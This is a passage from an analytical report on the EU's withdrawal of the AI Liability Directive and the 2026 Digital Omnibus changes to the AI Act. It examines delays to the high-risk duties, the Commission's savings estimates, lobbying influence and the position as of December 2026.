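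Virkkunen told the press that month that the aim was to make Europe more competitive, and denied that the Commission was giving in to Washington. Her explanation differs from the official one, because competitiveness would have been a reason to withdraw the directive even if governments had been close to agreement. It fits the growth argument and Bertuzzi's account of her role, but it was also the most convenient explanation for her to give. A Commission official told IMCO a few days later that the main reason was the difficulty of the file.

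In April members of the legal affairs committee questioned Virkkunen at length, and Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism* described her answers as evasive. According to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, she has also argued that member states would have applied the directive differently. Any directive carries that risk, which is a good reason to choose a regulation instead of going without common rules.

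Euractiv, a news site that covers EU politics, linked the withdrawal to Vance's attack on regulation earlier the same day. The timing doesn't rule out American influence. The Commission must have drafted most of its work programme before the speech, but it could have added the withdrawal, one line in an annex, at the last minute, and McGrath's public defence of the directive that day suggests that it may have decided late. However, Vance had not mentioned the directive, and Virkkunen wanted simpler rules regardless of the speech.

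Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wanted to know whether Vance had raised the matter when he met von der Leyen in Paris. The Commission did not answer his requests for documents, and in July 2025 he sued for access. Notes of that meeting, or a dated draft of the annex, could settle much of this question.

Voss blamed lobbyists for the withdrawal. Industry associations had called for it on 29 January in a joint statement, MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), arguing that the directive would add complexity, that its benefits were unclear and that it would harm EU competitiveness. Governments had already made the first two points in October, so they can't have taken them from the statement.

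The evidence of lobbying in Parliament is better. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who said that many of the stakeholders she had met wanted the proposal withdrawn because there was "no known case" that current law would not cover. Czechia also pointed to the lack of experience with such cases. But victims who can't get evidence tend not to sue, so one would expect a lack of court cases even if the problem were serious.

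Competitiveness also mattered to the parties. The EPP, the liberal Renew group and the nationalist Patriots all backed rejecting the directive in IMCO, and the EPP stressed competitiveness and simplification. Voss therefore opposed his own group as well as the Commission.

The Commission withdrew other proposals at the same time. One concerned patents on technology needed to meet technical standards, and Parliament had adopted its position on it in February 2024. Another would have settled which country's law applies when a creditor transfers a debt. The Commission said it withdrew both because it foresaw no agreement. Neither was about AI, which makes it less likely that an AI race, or American objections to AI rules, explains the withdrawals as a group.

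### Would the directive have helped European firms?

In 2022 the Commission argued that the directive would help growth. It cited a survey in which 43 per cent of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an obstacle, more than named any other external obstacle. Its economic study estimated that common liability rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent. The Commission estimated that the European AI market would gain €500 million to €1.1 billion in 2025, a small amount for an economy of the EU's size. Yet in February 2025 it was presenting the withdrawal of the same rules as a help to growth.

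Nannini argues against the withdrawal on competitiveness grounds. Without common rules, a company that sells AI across the EU faces 27 national systems for disclosing evidence and proving fault and causation. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, so a start-up that enters a new market also takes on new legal risks. Large American companies can afford lawyers in every country, but a small European firm often can't. In Nannini's view, the Commission withdrew a rule in the name of competitiveness even though it would have addressed the kind of fragmentation Draghi had complained about. In the Commission's consultation before the proposal, small firms were more favourable than other businesses to common rules that eased the burden of proof.

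The main weakness of this argument is that the draft would have harmonised little. It dealt with procedure, left fault and damage to national law, and let governments keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims. Companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. Verfassungsblog concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Nannini could answer that with a common minimum, companies would at least have known what evidence they might have to disclose. But his argument supports a stronger law better than it supports this draft. The 27 national systems existed before the withdrawal, and the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act already harmonise part of the field.

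Fragmentation would get worse if governments wrote their own AI liability laws. In 2022 the Commission warned that Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had mentioned in their AI strategies that they planned to clarify liability. By October 2024 Czechia thought its existing law should protect victims sufficiently, so at least one of those plans had become less urgent.

The Commission said in 2025 that it would draw lessons from the failed negotiations, but Parliament's history of the file lists no replacement. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not include the liability rules Voss and Benifei wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those whose breach would have helped victims prove their case under the directive.

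## Simplification, delay and deregulation: the changes to the AI Act

The Commission could withdraw the AI Liability Directive on its own, but it needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council to change the AI Act. The change with the largest effect was a delay. The Commission described the changes as simplification, while critics called them deregulation.

A change to the AI Act simplifies it if companies can give people the same protection, from the same date, with less work. A change delays the Act if the same protection starts later, and deregulates if people have less protection even once all the rules apply. The law of July 2026 did all three, and also added some protections.

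### From the Compass to the omnibus

In the Competitiveness Compass, its five-year plan of 29 January 2025, the Commission promised to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25 per cent, and by at least 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms. The targets covered EU law in general, so officials had a reason to look for savings in digital law before anyone had missed a deadline under the AI Act.

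Two weeks later, the Commission's work programme announced an omnibus on digital law for the end of the year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The programme also listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission may not yet have planned to delay the AI Act. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 was mainly about computing centres, data and skills, and it offered companies help with the Act's existing rules, including a service desk to answer their questions.

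In October 2025, national leaders asked the Commission to bring forward "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). In June they had said that simplification should not undermine predictability, which is hard to reconcile with moving a deadline less than nine months before it falls.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said that closing the innovation gap and cutting red tape were "key drivers to boost the EU's productivity" (Eunews, 2025). The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the savings from the whole digital package, which included the AI Act changes, at up to €5 billion by 2029.

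### What Parliament and the Council made of it

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and the European Parliament's two committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators missed their late April target for a deal because they disagreed about the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament passed the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

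| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other help were ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | Delay |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or other help were ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | Delay |
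| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 | Delay |
| AI literacy | Companies ensure that staff know enough | The Commission and governments encourage it | Companies support it, with no set level | Mild deregulation |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt | Required | Abolished | Required, on a shorter form | Mostly simplification |
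| Mid-sized firms | Same rules as large firms | Much of the relief that small firms get | Much of the relief that small firms get | Mostly simplification |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Similar duties move to machinery law | Depends on the new duties |
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Sole supervisor of more systems | Sole supervisor of more systems, with exceptions | Tightening |
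| "Nudifier" apps | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Tightening |

Some smaller changes simplify the rules without reducing anyone's protection. An organisation that has to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights can now refer to the assessment it has already made under the GDPR. A laboratory that wants to certify products under both the AI Act and another law, such as medical device law, applies once instead of twice.

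The relief for mid-sized firms is mostly simplification. It covers companies with up to 750 people and €150 million in annual turnover, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and they face lower maximum fines. The shorter form, which the Commission still has to write, will protect people as well as a long one if it covers the information inspectors need. The lower fines are a small piece of deregulation, since a company has less to lose by breaking the rules.

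### Sixteen months, or longer

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin once companies had the means to comply, so the duties could have started before December 2027 if the standards had come early. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to be ready, but this ruled out an earlier start. The duties now begin even if the standards are still missing. That protects the public from further delay, unless the legislators postpone the rules again, but companies could have to comply without the standards, which the delay was meant to prevent.

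The delay also has a permanent effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a company that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same model under the exemption. Hiring software launched in November 2027, for example, would have had to comply from the start under the original dates, but now never has to comply if its design stays much the same. Developers update software often, so many products will lose the exemption, but companies and regulators can argue about which updates count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

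The exemption was in the original Act, which set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for both kinds of high-risk system. The cut-off is now the date on which each set of duties begins, so the exemption covers another sixteen months of new products under Annex III and another two years under Annex I. The delay can therefore remove the duties for those products instead of postponing them.

The changes also delayed some help for companies. Governments now have until August 2027, instead of August 2026, to open the regulatory sandboxes that Draghi wanted to harmonise.

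### Where people may end up with less protection

The clearest case is AI literacy. From February 2025, companies had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. The final law instead requires them to "take measures to support" this knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level. A company could probably claim to have complied by circulating a short guide. Companies must still assign oversight of high-risk systems to trained people, so the change matters mainly for everyday uses, such as office staff pasting customers' letters into a chatbot.

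The law also narrows the meaning of "safety component", the test that makes many products high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is arguably what the original Act meant, since a feature such as recipe suggestions on a fridge was unlikely to endanger anyone. But the maker initially decides whether failure would be dangerous.

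AI in machines such as industrial robots now falls outside most of the AI Act. The Commission has to write similar requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If it does this well, manufacturers will have one set of rules and workers will lose no protection. The changes to the AI Act also let the Commission remove individual duties for other products, such as toys and lifts, where existing product law protects people equally well.

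Niestadt reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors raised a similar concern, warning that changes to medical device law could stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying to high-risk medical AI. Anyone assessing how well the EU protects patients from faulty diagnostic software will have to read the medical device rules as well as the AI Act.

### A register that cost €100 per company

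The Commission's plan to abolish one kind of registration was heavily disputed, even though registering costs little. The provider of a system in an Annex III area can decide that the system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into one format. The original Act made the provider record that decision in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement on the grounds that these systems pose no significant risk.

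Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, and without the register, journalists and rejected applicants would have had no easy way of finding out that a company had exempted itself. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which represent the authorities that enforce EU privacy law, opposed the change in a joint opinion of January 2026. Consumer groups, doctors and digital rights campaigners also opposed it. The Commission estimated that the change would save about €100 per company, or at most €148,500 a year across the EU.

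Parliament and the Council kept the register but shortened the registration form. Providers still state which exemption they rely on, but no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The data protection authorities also objected to weakening the literacy duty and asked for strict limits on a plan to let more companies use sensitive personal data to check their software for discrimination. To find out whether software treats ethnic minorities or disabled people worse, a company usually has to know who belongs to these groups, but EU privacy law normally forbids it to use such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission wanted to extend it to everyone else. Parliament and the Council accepted the extension but restored the condition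 that using the data must be strictly necessary, and they required companies to delete it afterwards. The extension could make discrimination easier to detect, but it could also expose more sensitive data to leaks.

### What the legislators kept and what they added

The Act still contains the core duties for high-risk systems, from risk management to human oversight. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendments keep the existing bans and do not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

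The code of practice for these models also remains. Independent experts drafted it with developers, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and developers that sign it commit to setting out in advance which risks would be unacceptable and how they will check for them. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

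Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code for the whole EU, on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code it finds adequate. This minor change leaves the part of the Act closest to AI safety nearly intact.

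The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models, gained powers. It alone now supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, and most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. It can enter offices, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. National authorities remain responsible for AI used in areas such as policing, border control and the courts.

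Supervision by the Commission helps companies as well as regulators, since a developer deals with one authority instead of 27. Some businesses had asked for it, and so had many governments, which were struggling to hire experts. The Commission expected to supervise at least 230 AI systems under the new powers, plus up to 100 on large platforms, and estimated that it would need 53 more staff. If it doesn't get them, supervision could be weaker despite the stronger law.

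Parliament and the Council each added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell an AI system made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if users can easily make them produce such pictures and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Most of the legislators who voted to help companies therefore also voted for a new duty on them, so they evidently did not see every AI rule as a disadvantage.

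### How the Commission reached €429.5 million

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. The staff paper gives the calculation for each change.

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay of the high-risk duties | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
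| Relief for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| Registration | 1,485 firms × €100 | €148,500 |

More than half of the total saving comes from AI literacy, and that figure is based on a guess. The Commission assumed that every EU firm that uses AI and has at least ten employees spends €1,000 a year on literacy because of the law. It had surveyed 44 companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. About 36 per cent of those answering put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17 per cent put it higher, at up to €50,000. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were over-represented and many firms would train their staff anyway. Both are good reasons to go below €10,000, but neither justifies €1,000 in particular. Assuming €500 instead would reduce the estimated saving by €111 million.

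The second largest figure is the extra cost of complying without standards. A fifth of the companies in the same survey expected their costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure. The Commission does not show how it got from these answers to an average of 34 per cent, but one can reproduce the number by taking 80 per cent for the top group and the midpoint for the next two:

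0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

This calculation works only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57 per cent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million, so the Commission may have understated the benefit of the delay. But companies worried about costs have more reason to answer such a survey, which may have led the Commission to overstate the benefit.

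The estimate for mid-sized firms appears to contain an error. The Commission started with 38,000 firms and assumed that 41 per cent use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of these make high-risk systems. That comes to about 520 firms, but the paper gives 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41 per cent is left out. The error hardly affects the total, but it matters for how the Commission presented the reform, because Eunews attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to measures for small and mid-sized firms, such as simpler documentation. In the staff paper, the relief for mid-sized firms is worth €2.5 million, and the savings reach €225 million only if the whole literacy figure is added.

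The final law will save less than the proposal would have, because Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement and part of the literacy duty. Excluding the savings proposed for those two items, companies will save at most about €206 million a year, nearly all of it from the delay. They will receive that saving only if the standards are ready by the new dates.

Even the full €429.5 million is about 0.05 per cent of the extra €750 to 800 billion a year that Draghi thought Europe needed to invest. But Draghi was more worried about products that European companies never develop than about the cost of their paperwork, so this comparison doesn't refute the growth argument. The Commission did not estimate the loss from those undeveloped products, or how many of them companies would develop because of the omnibus.

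The Commission also did not put a monetary value on the costs of delay. Its staff acknowledged that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. The calculation did not include people turned down for a job or a loan by faulty software in early 2027, or companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 and now compete with firms that waited.

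### The missing impact assessment

An impact assessment, the formal study of options, costs and benefits that usually accompanies an important proposal, would have required the Commission to examine such losses. The Commission did not do one, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Its own guidelines require an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission has a choice between policy options. Parliament had also asked in September 2025 for an assessment with every legislative proposal.

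The Commission's argument is reasonable for the single application for testing laboratories but much weaker for the high-risk rules. The Commission could have postponed all of these rules, postponed only the duties that depend on standards, or kept the dates and issued its own specifications. Each choice would have affected different people. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes.

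The best defence for skipping a full assessment is that the original deadline was less than nine months away when the Commission made its proposal, and an assessment could have taken most of that time. But the Commission was partly responsible for the hurry, since it had announced a digital omnibus in February and did not open its call for evidence on the package until 16 September. The call closed on 14 October, five weeks before the proposal.

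### Late standards

In the preamble to the final law, the European Union attributes the delay mainly to late standards and late national arrangements for supervising and certifying AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed the 31 August 2025 deadline for standards the Commission had requested in May 2023. Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

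In the Commission's consultation, companies that develop AI complained most about the lack of standards and guidance, which 62 of them named as an obstacle, while 52 named uncertainty about which rules applied to them. Small firms in a separate panel named uncertainty more often (30 per cent) than access to standards and other help (18 per cent). A delay does little to help a small firm that can't tell whether the Act covers it. Respondents of all kinds asked for targeted changes rather than a major overhaul.

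The Commission was also partly to blame. The standards bodies began work before the legislators had finished the Act, and the Commission did not update its request to match the final text until June 2025, more than ten months after the Act entered into force. It could also have written its own common specifications, as the Act allows.

Late standards are therefore a good explanation for a delay, and they explain why the Commission first tied the new dates to them. They do not explain the changes to AI literacy or registration, which need no technical standards. Those changes are better explained by the general drive to reduce paperwork and by companies' complaints about that paperwork.

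### European letters and American lobbying

In July 2025 the heads of companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked the EU in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, had called for a pause in June. The Commission publicly refused the companies' request within days.

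By November the Commission had changed its mind about the high-risk rules. By then the standards bodies and many governments had missed their deadlines, and Draghi had called for a pause limited to high-risk systems. The Commission proposed what Draghi had asked for, but not the rest of what the companies wanted. The companies' letter probably helped to make a delay respectable, but the missed deadlines gave the Commission a reason it could defend to supporters of the Act.

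Campaigners emphasise the influence of American companies more. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the lobbying monitors Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposals with what technology companies had asked for and describes the package as an early Christmas present for Trump and his "tech oligarchs". The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports the two organisations' finding that Google, Microsoft and Meta met far-right groups in the European Parliament more often before the proposal. Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure* reports their estimate that the industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023.

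The figures measure lobbying effort and access. Lobbyists declare their own spending in the EU's transparency register, so the totals depend on the accuracy of those declarations. They also cover lobbying on all the laws that matter to companies, including the DSA and the DMA, which the package did not change. The meetings with the far right may have mattered for later votes on digital law, but the AI omnibus hardly depended on them, since only nine committee members voted against it.

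Comparing demands with results is a better method, as long as the failed demands are counted too. Niestadt lists enough demands to attempt this. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and got them. However, the Commission itself had proposed these as the latest possible dates, and the Council and Parliament also wanted certainty. CCIA also asked for a one-year grace period for marking synthetic content from systems already on sale. The Commission had offered six months, and the legislators cut this to four.

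European lobbies had mixed success as well. Telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules to apply only from a year after the standards were ready, and supported ending the registration requirement, but got neither. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on the standards, but those who preferred fixed dates won. In a joint letter in March 2026, business associations asked for AI in regulated products to come under each sector's own law, but only machinery makers got this in full.

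Industry therefore got its most important request, a delay of the high-risk rules, but lost several smaller ones. European manufacturers, American platforms, many public authorities and Draghi all favoured the delay, so it is hard to tell how much influence any one of them had. The AI Act was never the main obstacle for the smaller companies that the European Digital SME Alliance represents. The Alliance supported the omnibus but said that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and asked for public buyers to favour European suppliers.

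### The position in December 2026

The ban on nudifier apps has just taken effect, and generative systems that were on sale before August must now mark their output. The duties on hiring software and other Annex III systems take effect in a year. The Commission has until August 2027 to explain how makers of regulated products can combine the AI Act with existing product law, and until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their sale. If it publishes that guidance at the September deadline, companies will have three months to use it before the first high-risk duties apply.

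The second half of the digital package is a separate proposal on data law. According to the European Commission's *Digital package*, it would simplify cookie banners and clarify when developers may train AI on personal data without asking for consent. It would also narrow what counts as personal data for a company that cannot identify the people concerned. Privacy campaigners consider it the more dangerous half. The law of July 2026 included none of this proposal, which needed its own agreement between Parliament and the Council.

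In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has wasted its chance and only given itself more time. She believes that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, so a later date does not answer her objection. She is right that most of the demands are the same as before, though the changes may matter to makers of machinery and to companies that never trained their staff.

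The value of the delay depends on the standards. If they arrive well before December 2027, companies will comply more cheaply and the public will have waited sixteen months for rules that work better. If they don't, the EU will have to decide again whether to postpone the rules, this time with a precedent for doing so. It may reopen the Act anyway. The Commission is studying the combined effect of its digital laws and expects to propose further changes in the second half of its term, which begins in mid-2027. Companies could then be preparing for the high-risk duties while legislators rewrite them.
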